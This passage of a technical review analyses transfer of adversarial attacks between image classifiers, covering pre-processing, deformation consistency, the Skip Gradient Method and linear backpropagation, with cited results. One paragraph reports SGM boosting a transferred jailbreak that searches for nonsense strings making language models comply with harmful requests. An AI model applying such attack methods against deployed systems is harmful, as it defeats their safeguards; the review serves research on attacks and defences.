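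**Resizing** could affect transfer much more. Suppose the target shrinks the image by averaging each block of four pixels. If the surrogate does the same, its gradient has the same sign for all four pixels, so FGSM moves them together and the average shifts by the full $\epsilon$. If the surrogate works at full resolution and the four gradient signs are unrelated, the shifts partly cancel and the average typically moves by only $\epsilon/2$. Neighbouring pixels usually have related gradients, so the reduction would be smaller in practice.

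**Greyscale conversion** has a similar effect across colour channels. A target that receives only the average of the red, green and blue channels is unaffected by any perturbation that raises one channel and lowers another by the same amount. If a colour surrogate's gradients in the three channels were unrelated, only $1/\sqrt{3}$ of the gradient's length, or about 58%, would lie in directions that affect the target. Gradient similarity could then not exceed about 0.58, however alike the networks were otherwise.

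**Cropping** removes the part of the perturbation outside the crop. A target that keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels of a 256 by 256 image discards 23% of the pixels. If the perturbation budget limits each colour value separately, the remaining pixels keep their full perturbation, so cropping should weaken the attack only slightly unless the surrogate relied on the borders.

**JPEG compression** converts blocks of the image into frequency components and rounds each component to a multiple of some step size. With a step of 10, a component of 12 becomes 10. A perturbation that raises the component to 14 disappears because 14 also rounds to 10, while one that raises it to 16 changes the result to 20. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so even an attacker who knows about the compression has to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation.

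Testing these predictions requires surrogates and targets both with and without each step. Yun and colleagues mention methods that clean up an input before classification among the standard defences, but a typical test of such a defence does not provide this comparison because it adds the step only to the target. If the attack then fails more often, the step may remove perturbations made with any surrogate, or only those made with surrogates that lack the step. In the resizing example, the step protects only against surrogates that lack it, since an attacker who shrinks images in the same way regains the attack's full effect.

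In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments on medical images, the surrogate and target always shared their pre-processing, so its contribution to the transfer rates cannot be separated out. When the target is a commercial service, its pre-processing is unknown but is the same whichever surrogate is used.

An attacker may not need to know the target's pre-processing. Averaging gradients over randomly resized, cropped and greyscale copies of an image favours perturbations that survive all of these steps. Transformations during the attack should therefore help for a reason besides smoother gradients. This also suggests that a developer would gain little by keeping such steps secret.

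## Deformation consistency regularisation

Augmentation with warped images trains a network to label them correctly. Deformation consistency regularisation also penalises the network when its output for a warped image differs from its output for the original. If two networks learn to ignore the same distortions, their gradients might become more alike.

No published experiment seems to have tested this. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that varied the penalty on both surrogate and target and measured transfer, though one may still exist, for instance in a medical journal. The closest study was by Wu and colleagues, who penalised sensitivity in every direction and only on the surrogate.

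### The two forms of the penalty

In classification, a slightly stretched photograph of a cat is still a cat, so the output should not change. With $T_v$ for a warp that moves each pixel by a displacement field $v$, and $d$ for some measure of the difference between two outputs, the training loss is

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_v\left[d\big(f(x),\,f(T_v(x))\big)\right]$$

A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as lung or heart, so its output should stretch along with the image. Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation via Learning Consistency under Transformations*, therefore compare the outputs for two warped copies of an image after aligning them:

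$$L_{\text{sup}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t_1,t_2}\left[d\Big((t_2\circ t_1^{-1})\big(f(t_1(x))\big),\; f(t_2(x))\Big)\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{sup}}$ is the ordinary loss on labelled images. The network segments both copies. The method then undoes the first warp on the first segmentation, applies the second warp, and compares the result with the second segmentation. The added term also works on unlabelled images. The 2020 list of "similarity-promoting" settings by Bortsova and colleagues gives no reference for deformation consistency, but the shared first author suggests that the term refers to this method. *Transformation Consistent Self-ensembling Model for Semi-supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (2019) applies a similar penalty to skin lesions, the optic disc and the liver.

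The 2019 experiments used 247 chest X-rays and measured overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together. With five labelled training images, average overlap was 74.2% for a network trained only on warped images and their labels, 76.4% with the penalty, and 85.4% when the penalty also covered unlabelled images. With 100 labelled images, the penalty raised average overlap only from 90.6% to 90.9%. The penalised networks usually fitted the labelled training images no better than the others. The penalty therefore seems to lead to a different solution, which is necessary for it to affect similarity. The paper reports no adversarial attacks.

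### Which directions the penalty covers

For a small displacement, the brightness at pixel $p$ of the warped image is approximately

$$x(p+v(p)) \approx x(p)+v(p)\cdot\nabla_p x(p)$$

where $\nabla_p x$ is the slope of the brightness across the image, not a loss gradient. Collecting these slopes in a matrix $A_x$ gives $T_v(x)\approx x+A_xv$. If $d$ is the squared distance and the random displacements average zero with covariance $\Sigma$, the classification penalty becomes

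$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|f(T_v(x))-f(x)\|^2 \approx \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_fA_xv\|^2=\|J_fA_x\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F^2$$

where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the network's output. The Jacobian penalty discussed earlier shrinks $J_f$ in all directions. This one shrinks it only along changes that a small warp can produce. Take a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 50, 50. Shifting it by half a pixel gives 10, 30, 50, 50, so only the pixel at the edge changes. No warp can add noise to the flat parts of the row, and the network can remain highly sensitive to such noise.

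The loss gradient is $\nabla_xL=J_f^{\top}\nabla_fL$, so if the penalty reached zero, the gradient would have no component along these deformation directions. In segmentation, the first-order condition is instead $J_fA_xv\approx A_{f(x)}v$, so the network still responds to a warp, but its output moves with the image.

Smooth warps cover very few of the directions in which an image can change. The 2019 method drew random displacements of up to 1,000 pixels and smoothed them with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 100 pixels. The smoothing cancels most of the movement. By a rough calculation, the typical displacement is about 1.6 pixels along each axis, which is small enough for the expansion to be a reasonable approximation. On an image 512 pixels wide, displacement fields this smooth have only around ten effective directions, compared with the image's 262,144 pixel values.

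### A prediction for gradient similarity

The expansion leads to a prediction about two classifiers that share the penalty, which nobody appears to have tested. Suppose that a share $r$ of each network's squared gradient length lies along deformation directions. Let $S_{\text{in}}$ be the cosine between the two networks' gradients within those directions, and $S_{\text{out}}$ the cosine outside them. Without the penalty, the gradient similarity is

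$$S=r\,S_{\text{in}}+(1-r)\,S_{\text{out}}$$

If the penalty removes the deformation component from both gradients and changes nothing else, the similarity becomes $S_{\text{out}}$, a change of $r(S_{\text{out}}-S_{\text{in}})$. Training both networks with the penalty would therefore make their gradients more similar if they were less similar along deformations than in other directions, and less similar if the reverse were true.

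With $r=0.1$, $S_{\text{in}}=0.05$ and $S_{\text{out}}=0.15$, similarity rises from 0.140 to 0.150 when both networks have the penalty. When only one has it, similarity is $\sqrt{1-r}\,S_{\text{out}}$, or 0.142. The matching effect on similarity is 0.150 + 0.140 − 2 × 0.142, or about 0.005. The same calculation for mixup, using similarities measured on CIFAR-10, gives 0.228. With broad, smooth warps, $r$ could be far below 0.1, so the predicted effect is close to zero.

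This prediction assumes that nothing else changes, but training with the penalty could also lead a network to rely on different features. For segmentation, the penalty might raise $S_{\text{in}}$ instead, because two accurate networks produce similar outputs, which should therefore move in similar ways.

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem about the opposite extreme, where invariance rules out almost every direction. The theorem covers linear classifiers that must give the same label to every circular shift of a training image, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other. The classifier with the widest margin then gives every pixel the same weight, so it can use only average brightness. The paper does not discuss transfer, but the theorem implies that two such classifiers trained on different images have a gradient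 similarity of 1 if the same class is brighter in both training sets.

This agreement makes both classifiers easy to attack. For a task with one white dot and one black dot on grey backgrounds, the distance from an image to the decision boundary falls from 1 to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixels, or about 0.036 for a 28 by 28 image. Slightly brightening or darkening the whole image would fool every such classifier. Deep networks can ignore shifts and still use much more information than the average brightness, so they need not be nearly this easy to attack.

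### Does invariance make a target easier to hit?

Singla and colleagues also found that trained networks were less robust when they were more shift-invariant. On MNIST, they varied the padding of a network with one convolutional layer, and the share of images that kept their label after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%. The more shift-invariant versions were less accurate under PGD. Larger networks showed the same association, but they differed in many other ways.

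The effect of shift invariance on robustness depends on the data. On one synthetic dataset, where each class consisted of random orthogonal vectors, the average perturbation needed to fool a shift-invariant network had a length of 0.024 to 0.033, compared with 0.060 to 0.113 for a fully connected one. On another, built from sine and cosine waves, the shift-invariant network was harder to fool (0.251 to 0.326, compared with 0.103 to 0.129). Shifting a wave only produces a mixture of the same sine and cosine, whereas the shifts of a random vector point in many new directions. Invariance may therefore do most harm when it rules out many directions that could have separated the classes. By that reasoning, consistency under a few smooth warps should do little harm.

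Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that a similar conflict exists in a simple model task. One feature predicts the label well, but a shift of up to three pixels can move it to any of 49 positions. A classifier that relies on this feature can resist small pixel noise, but a shift can hide the feature. Ignoring all 49 positions makes the classifier resistant to shifts, but it then has to rely on other features that pixel noise can overwhelm.

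Results for other kinds of invariance conflict. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that layers designed to respond predictably to rotation and scaling improved accuracy under FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Singla and colleagues cite earlier work in which Kamath and colleagues found that networks with more rotation invariance were less robust, including networks with this kind of layer. In all these studies the invariance comes from the architecture or the augmentation, not from a consistency penalty, so they give only weak reason to expect the penalty to make a target easier to attack.

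### Evidence from related penalties

Xia and Li (2020), in *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients*, penalise the gradient of the loss with respect to the displacement field:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_vL(\theta,T_v(x),y)\big\|^2 \quad\text{at } v=0$$

By the chain rule, this gradient is the input gradient multiplied by the derivative of the warp. For a greyscale image, the squared norm is then

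$$\|\nabla_vL\|^2=\sum_p\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x(p)}\right)^2\|\nabla_px(p)\|^2$$

This is the input gradient penalty with each pixel weighted by the local contrast. Every pixel can move separately, so the penalty covers far more directions than consistency under smooth warps does. By the argument above, it can also change gradient similarity more.

Xia and Li tested the flow gradient penalty against attacks that move pixels instead of changing their colours. With standard training, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 91.0% clean accuracy and 7.2% accuracy under a multi-step attack of this kind. These figures were 81.8% and 48.5% with their strongest input gradient penalty, and 83.0% and 58.6% with their weakest flow gradient penalty. Penalising deformation directions evidently protects a network against deformations, but the attacks targeted each network directly, so we can infer little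 from them about pixel noise crafted on a surrogate.

The closest transfer result comes from Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*. They added a consistency term to adversarial training, with two randomly augmented copies of each image, $T_1(x)$ and $T_2(x)$, and a separate adversarial perturbation for each:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\Big(\hat f(T_1(x)+\delta_1)\,\Big\|\,\hat f(T_2(x)+\delta_2)\Big)$$

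JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\hat f$ gives the network's class probabilities after sharpening. The target was a ResNet-18 variant trained on CIFAR-10, and the surrogate was a wide ResNet adversarially trained without the term. At a budget of 8/255, the new method raised the target's accuracy under transferred PGD from 68.25% to 74.21%. The gains were smaller with two other forms of adversarial training, TRADES (68.96% to 70.91%) and MART (69.19% to 72.20%).

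The consistency term probably accounts for little of the transfer gain of about 6 points. The baselines used only cropping and flipping, while the new method also used AutoAugment, a much more varied set of distortions. Under direct PGD attacks, switching to AutoAugment raised accuracy from 44.86% to 55.18%, and adding the term raised it only to 56.38%. If the transfer gain divides in the same proportions, the term contributed about 0.6 points. Clean accuracy also rose by nearly 2 points, which could explain some of the gain. The surrogate was trained without the term, so any protection the term gave could come from the mismatch between the two models.

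Tack and colleagues also tried a term without the perturbations, which is much closer to deformation consistency. It raised clean accuracy from 85.41% to 88.01% but lowered accuracy under direct PGD from 55.18% to 53.11%. This is a small sign that consistency on clean images can make a target easier to attack, although AutoAugment changes colours and hides patches as well as distorting shapes.

Warping can also be part of the attack. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*, warp the image at random while computing the perturbation. They first adjust each warp to lower the surrogate's loss, so that it doesn't destroy the image's content, and then update the perturbation to raise the loss on the warped image. They report better transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. The surrogate's weights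 never change, so these results cannot show how training for consistency would affect transfer. As with mixup, using warping in the attack and using it in training could even have opposite effects.

### An experiment to separate the effects

A direct test would follow the design suggested for the learning rate, training surrogates and targets with and without the penalty, attacking all four combinations and calculating the matching effect. Every network should be trained on the same labelled warped images, so that only $\lambda$ differs. Otherwise the effect of the augmentation would be mistaken for an effect of the penalty, as may have happened with AutoAugment.

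CIFAR-10 would be a convenient dataset, with PGD at 4/255 to leave room for transfer to rise or fall. Each setting needs several random seeds. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) shows a useful way to estimate the noise. It compares two surrogates that differ only in their random starting weights, attacks 100 targets from each, and counts how often both attacks have the same outcome.

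The experimenter should also vary how smooth the warps are and measure $r$, $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{out}}$ for each pair of networks. If the prediction is right, the matching effect will be negligible for broad warps and may grow as the warps become more local and cover more directions. A large matching effect with broad warps would mean that the penalty changes what the networks learn well beyond the directions it covers.

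## Skip connections and the gradients that transfer

Bortsova and colleagues also list popular architectures such as ResNets among possible "similarity-promoting" settings. The concern goes back to *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which found that a ResNet makes a better surrogate when the attacker uses more of the gradient from its skip connections and less of the rest. In one case, transfer success rose from 26.6% to 57.2%. This finding is about how to use a surrogate, so it doesn't by itself show that skip connections make two networks alike.

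### From blocks to paths

A residual block has two routes from its input to its output. The residual branch, usually two or three convolutional layers, computes $R_i$, and the skip connection adds the block's input to the result:

$$z_i = z_{i-1} + R_i(z_{i-1})$$

The gradient flows back along the same two routes. If $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the branch in block $i$, the gradient at the input of three successive blocks is

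$$\nabla_{z_0}L = \big[(I+J_3)(I+J_2)(I+J_1)\big]^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_3}L$$

where each identity matrix $I$ comes from a skip connection. Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms:

$$I + J_1 + J_2 + J_3 + J_2J_1 + J_3J_1 + J_3J_2 + J_3J_2J_1$$

Each term is one path for the gradient. The first path skips all three branches, and the last passes through all of them. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so a network with $L$ blocks has $2^L$. A plain network such as VGG has no skip connections, so its gradient must pass through every layer.

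Wu and colleagues began with a small experiment on the last three blocks of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. At each block, they restricted the gradient to either the skip connection or the residual branch. They attacked 5,000 images using the basic iterative method with a budget of 16/255, then tested the resulting adversarial images on a VGG19. Skipping the last two residual branches raised the success rate against VGG19 from 52.52% to 62.10%, while the path through all three branches had the lowest success rate.

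In a longer follow-up, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) note that attacks are less successful if the attacker removes all of the gradient except the part that passes through the skip connections. They attribute this to the loss of information about the input.

### The Skip Gradient Method

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) weakens the branches instead of removing them. During the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by a decay factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, each time it goes through a residual branch:

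$$\nabla_{z_0}L_{\text{SGM}} = \big[(I+\gamma J_3)(I+\gamma J_2)(I+\gamma J_1)\big]^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_3}L$$

The gradient along a path through $k$ branches is therefore multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The forward pass does not change, so the surrogate makes the same predictions. The attacker then runs FGSM or PGD with the altered gradient, which requires no extra computation.

Suppose every branch derivative is 1. Without decay, the three brackets multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the path that skips every branch contributes 1/8 of the gradient, or 12.5%. With a decay factor of 0.5, the product is 1.5³ = 3.375, and the same path contributes 1/3.375, or about 30%. The table gives the shares for every path length.

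| Branches on the path | Number of paths | No decay | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 29.6% | 57.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 37.5% | 44.4% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 3 | 37.5% | 22.2% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

The total gradient also shrinks, but FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each entry, so only the change in the mix of paths affects them.

### Results on ImageNet

In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues ran PGD for 10 steps at 16/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images that every surrogate classified correctly. The table shows untargeted success rates for their best ResNet and their best DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. The decay factor was 0.2 for the ResNet and 0.5 for the DenseNet.

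| Target | ResNet-152, PGD | ResNet-152, SGM | DenseNet-201, PGD | DenseNet-201, SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 45.0% | 79.9% | 57.6% | 82.7% |
| SENet-154 | 29.4% | 61.8% | 39.8% | 72.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 26.6% | 57.2% | 36.0% | 65.5% |
| Inception-v4 | 21.0% | 48.6% | 31.8% | 58.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 19.1% | 45.4% | 25.9% | 55.0% |

These gains of 25 to 35 points are larger than the variation between runs, which was below one point. Both attacks fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time, so the gains do not come from fooling it more often.

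SGM also improved other attacks. Examples made on DenseNet-201 with momentum and random resizing of the input fooled other standard networks 71% to 87% of the time, and adding SGM raised this to 81% to 94%. Against three networks adversarially trained using examples made on other networks, PGD from ResNet-152 succeeded 7% to 12% of the time, compared with 20% to 32% for SGM. SGM helped single-step attacks much less, raising the rate at which FGSM from ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 from 25.7% to 29.4%.

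SGM's perturbations were somewhat larger than PGD's under the same budget. The root-mean-square change to a colour value was 7.71 steps out of 255 for SGM and 6.29 for PGD. Larger perturbations tend to transfer better, so this may account for part of SGM's gain. It can't account for most of the gain, because PGD with momentum produced much larger perturbations (12.55) but fooled Inception-v3 less often than SGM did. With ResNet-152 as the source network, PGD with momentum fooled Inception-v3 50.2% of the time.

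Wu and colleagues conclude that a surrogate with more skip connections produces more transferable attacks. Their results support this only when the attack uses SGM, and even then not in every case. With ordinary PGD against Inception-v3, success ranged only from 22.8% to 26.6% across five ResNets, from ResNet-18 with 8 residual blocks to ResNet-152 with 50. Against VGG19, ordinary attacks became weaker as the ResNets grew deeper. DenseNets were better surrogates than ResNets with and without SGM, but the two differ in more than the number of skip connections.

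There is also little sign that SGM helps more when the target, like the source, has skip connections. It should do so if sharing these connections made networks alike in the ways that SGM exploits. With ResNet-152 as the source, SGM's average gain was 29.6 points against three targets with skip connections (DenseNet-201, SENet-154 and Inception-ResNet-v2) and 31.0 points against three without them (VGG19, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4). With DenseNet-201 as the source, the corresponding averages were 29.4 and 27.2 points. These gains do not measure whether residual networks are easier targets overall.

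### Choosing the decay factor

The best decay factor depends on the surrogate. Wu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1. Transfer from ResNets kept improving as the factor fell to 0.2, whereas transfer from DenseNets was best at about 0.5. Attacks from ResNet-152 on Inception-v3 succeeded 26.6% of the time without decay, 44.8% with a factor of 0.5 and 57.2% with a factor of 0.2.

The choice of factor hardly depended on the target, so an attacker with a DenseNet-201 surrogate and an unknown target can tune the factor on any other network they have, such as a VGG19. In this study, that procedure also gave the best value for SENet-154.

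### Transformers and networks without skip connections

Wang and colleagues extended SGM to other architectures. A vision transformer block contains two residual branches in a row, one for self-attention and one for a small fully connected network, so SGM can be used directly by applying the decay to each branch.

Inception-v3 has no skip connections, but its blocks contain parallel paths of different lengths. In the typical block that Wang and colleagues describe, two of the four paths have one convolutional layer and the others have two and three. The extended method multiplies the gradient by $\gamma$ at every convolutional layer:

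$$\nabla_{z_0}L = \big[\gamma P_1 + \gamma P_2 + \gamma^2 P_3 + \gamma^3 P_4\big]^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_1}L$$

where $P_1$ to $P_4$ are the Jacobians of the four paths. The paper calls these shorter paths generalised skip connections.

The table shows success rates for PGD without and with SGM, at a perturbation limit of 16/255 and a decay factor of 0.6. TNT-S is a vision transformer, and the other targets are convolutional.

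| Surrogate | VGG16 | SENet-154 | Inception-v4 | TNT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.0% → 58.7% | 17.8% → 37.9% | 13.7% → 27.0% | 13.3% → 23.9% |
| ViT-B | 16.3% → 21.0% | 7.6% → 10.7% | 7.6% → 9.1% | 26.0% → 32.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 29.7% → 45.4% | 11.8% → 20.1% | 29.6% → 44.9% | 10.0% → 17.2% |

SGM helped in every case, although the gains from the transformer were small. Inception-v3 gained almost as much as ResNet-50, so SGM can work without literal skip connections. The best factor was about 0.6 for Inception-v3 and about 0.2 for ResNet-50. A few figures in the paper look like errors, including a 99.98% success rate from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 and two identical rows of results for the transformer, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on them.

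Wang and colleagues also combined SGM with a ResNet-50 surrogate that had undergone mild adversarial training. Attacks made on this surrogate without SGM fooled SENet-154 75.2% of the time, and adding SGM raised this to 83.5%. SGM can therefore improve transfer further even when the surrogate's training has already improved its gradients.

SGM was also tested on language models. The attack uses Vicuna-7B as the surrogate and searches for a string of seemingly meaningless text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. When one string had to work for many requests, SGM raised the average success rate against Pythia-12B from 50.5% to 70.0%, and against Vicuna-13B from 2% to 6%. These averages come from only two runs.

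Researchers still use SGM as a baseline. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) includes it among twelve established attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate for classification.

### Do skip paths expose shared features?

Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose low-level information that different architectures share. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and skip connections pass these features forward unchanged. On this view, the later branches add surrogate-specific details to the gradient, and decay removes some of them.

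This explanation predicts that decay will help against many kinds of target, and that too much decay will hurt because the gradient also needs information about the class. Both predictions hold, but other explanations could make them too. This one also predicts, more specifically, that weakening only the late branches will give most of the benefit. In the ResNet-18 experiment, skipping only the last two of eight branches raised success by about 10 points, but the experiment did not include skipping two early branches for comparison.

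When Wang and colleagues lowered the decay factor on a DenseNet-121 from 1 to 0.5, the parts of an image that mattered to the attack spread from small patches to much of the object. The attacks also became more effective against a ResNet-50, whose average confidence in the correct class for one image fell from 41.35% to almost zero. These results fit the idea of more general features, but they come from four images that the networks classified with high confidence.

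They also prove that, for some decay factor, the SGM direction aligns better with the direction away from typical images of the class. The proof covers a network with two inputs and one residual block, and makes assumptions about the branch's derivatives. It shows that SGM can help in principle, but it doesn't explain the size of the gains in deep networks.

### Does a residual network act like many shallow ones?

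The path expansion comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). Attacking several networks together usually improves transfer, so if a residual network behaves like a collection of networks, attacking it might bring a similar benefit.

Veit and colleagues tested the idea by deleting parts of trained networks. Their residual network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and classified CIFAR-10 images. Deleting any one residual branch barely changed its error, apart from a modest rise at the blocks that shrink the image. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. With ten branches deleted, the residual network's error was still only about 20%. Shuffling the order of its blocks also made the error rise gradually, as expected if many paths contribute and no single path is essential.

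They then measured how much gradient each path contributes. Most paths pass through about half of the 54 branches, but the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of branches a path passes through, so almost all of the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 branches. These are only 0.45% of all paths. When they retrained the network using mainly such short paths, its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network.

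The range of 5 to 17 is about what one would expect if each branch shrinks the gradient to roughly a quarter of its size, which gives a typical path of 11 branches. By the same calculation, setting SGM's decay factor to 0.5 would shorten the typical path to about 6 branches, and setting it to 0.2 would shorten it to about 3. SGM therefore strengthens the ordinary gradient's existing bias towards short paths.

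Two other papers support the view of residual networks as ensembles. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) found that a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, close to the 6.37% and 6.61% of two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of parameters. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) describes the ensemble as dynamic, with its effective capacity changing mainly through the scaling factor in batch normalisation.

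But averaging over many networks doesn't explain why SGM works, because the ordinary gradient already includes every path. If transfer depended mainly on the number of paths, ResNet-152, which has about 10¹⁵, should be a far better surrogate under PGD than ResNet-18, which has 256. Against Inception-v3, it was ahead by only about 3 points.

Decay also makes the weights on the paths less even. One way to count the effective number of paths is to divide the square of their total weight by the sum of their squared weights. In the three-block example, this number falls from 8 without decay to 5.8 at a decay factor of 0.5 and 2.7 at 0.2. Transfer from real ResNets improves over the same range of factors, so wider averaging cannot be the cause.

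The shallowness of the paths could still matter, but SGM does not seem to work by matching the target's depth. Wu and colleagues found that the best decay factor was about the same for VGG19, SENet-154 and Inception-v3. If short paths resembled shallow networks and therefore transferred best to shallow targets, the best factor should have differed, because under ordinary attacks shallow ResNets transferred better to VGG19 and deep ones to the other two.

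Another explanation is that short paths contain less that is specific to the surrogate. This is close to the one based on shared features, and the Inception experiments support it. Removing the path with three convolutional layers gave the best transfer to VGG19, and applying the decay at every layer worked better than applying it once per path. A penalty that grows with path length evidently helps even where there is no skip connection.

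### Does a more linear backward pass explain it?

Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, returned to Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that attacks transfer because networks behave much like linear models. Most of the non-linearity in a convolutional network comes from ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. In the backward pass, a ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative. For a simple residual branch $R(z) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1z)$, the Jacobian is

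$$J = W_2 M W_1$$

where the mask $M$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive input and a 0 for each negative one.

Their method, linear backpropagation (LinBP), leaves the forward pass unchanged but drops the mask from the later layers in the backward pass. They first tested it on a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10, using a repeated FGSM attack with a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255). The attack's success rate rose from 64.3% to 91.6% against a wide ResNet and from 61.9% to 89.9% against a DenseNet. Changes to the backward pass can therefore improve transfer even when the source network, like VGG19, has no skip connections and only one path length.

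Removing the same ReLUs from both the forward and backward passes also improved transfer after some fine-tuning. During the fine-tuning, transfer peaked just after the learning rate was cut and then declined. Gubri and colleagues later found a similar pattern in ordinary surrogates.

SGM also makes the backward pass more linear, because skip connections contain no ReLUs. If this were the whole explanation, SGM should add little once the masks are gone. Guo and colleagues' treatment of ResNets makes it possible to check. Dropping the mask alone would let more gradient through the branch and so reduce the share that comes from the skip connection. To prevent this, they rescale the branch's contribution to its usual size:

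$$I + \alpha W_2W_1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|W_2MW_1\|}{\|W_2W_1\|}$$

LinBP therefore changes the direction of the branch's gradient but keeps its size, while SGM changes the size but keeps the direction. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 0.03, average success over five targets was 22.2% for the basic attack, 32.0% with SGM, 46.2% with LinBP and 52.0% with both. SGM added about 10 points by itself and about 6 on top of LinBP, so the two effects overlap somewhat, but shortening the paths evidently helps even when the branches are already more linear.

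A broader comparison gives stronger evidence against linearity as a general explanation. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) made attacks on each of ten networks at 8/255 and tested them on the other nine. The transfer success rates below are 100% minus the targets' accuracy, which they report for images that every network classified correctly.

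| Surrogate | Basic attack | SGM | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 27.4% | 24.2% |
| VGG-19 | 8.8% | not applicable | 13.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 6.3% | not tested | 7.1% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 4.5% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 11.7% | 28.6% | 11.0% |
| ViT-B | 9.7% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| DeiT-B | 9.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| BEiT-B | 10.4% | 16.3% | 7.4% |
| Swin-B | 5.2% | 9.5% | 4.4% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 5.6% | 9.0% | 3.9% |

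SGM improved the attack from all eight surrogates it was tested on. LinBP helped only with the three older convolutional networks and made the attack slightly worse with the other seven. All three researchers who introduced LinBP also worked on this comparison, so it is unlikely to be biased against their method.

SGM also beat LinBP on ResNet-50 in the later study, the reverse of the earlier result, perhaps because the later study included transformers among its targets. The weights can also matter. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* notes that recent torchvision ResNets use stronger data augmentation and are more robust, so "ResNet-50" may refer to differently trained networks in different papers.

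The results changed again when Li and colleagues used a stronger basic attack, with momentum and several random changes to the image. SGM's advantage over the basic attack shrank from 15 points to 4 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate (68.0% against 64.3%), but grew to 25 with EfficientNetV2-M (72.2% against 47.0%). LinBP now raised success from 66.4% to 81.2% with ConvNeXt-B, but lowered it from 47.0% to 9.9% with EfficientNetV2-M. A more linear backward pass can therefore improve transfer, but the effect depends on the surrogate and the rest of the attack, whereas preferring short paths, as SGM does, has helped much more consistently.

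This favours the explanation based on shared features, but mostly by elimination, because success rates don't show what the short paths contain. A more direct test could use Veit and colleagues' method of sending the gradient along one randomly chosen path, and measure the cosine between that gradient and the target's full gradient for paths of each length. If short paths expose shared features, the cosine should fall as paths get longer. If the benefit comes from averaging, single paths of every length should align poorly and only their sum should align well. If it comes from linearity, dropping the ReLU masks should raise the cosine for paths of the same length.

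## Are residual networks more vulnerable?

Bortsova and colleagues describe ResNets and skip connections as "found to increase adversarial vulnerability", citing Wu and colleagues. But Wu and colleagues studied attacks generated using residual networks, and did not test whether attacks fool residual networks more often than plain ones. Their result concerns the attacker's network, so it is not evidence that developers should give up skip connections in their own.

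If residual networks are more vulnerable as targets, the same attack should succeed more often against a network with skip connections than against an otherwise identical network without them. The cleanest test is to train one design with and without skip connections and attack both versions from the same surrogates. The closest available comparisons use white-box attacks, which show how sensitive a network is to perturbations computed from its own gradient but not whether perturbations computed from another network's gradient would fool it.

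### The same network with and without skip connections

Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020) found in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* that skip connections usually made networks more robust. They trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 alongside "chain" versions with the skip connections removed. The connections have no weights, so both versions had the same number of parameters. Under white-box FGSM, the narrower residual networks were consistently more robust than their chain versions.

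The wider networks gave less consistent results. With 18 and 24 convolutional layers, the chain versions were more robust. The researchers noticed that the residual versions had reached zero training loss very quickly, so their weights stopped changing before the stage of training when robustness usually improved most. Very deep chain networks, however, struggled to learn the task at all. Skip connections therefore change how training proceeds, which makes it hard to isolate their effect on the finished network.

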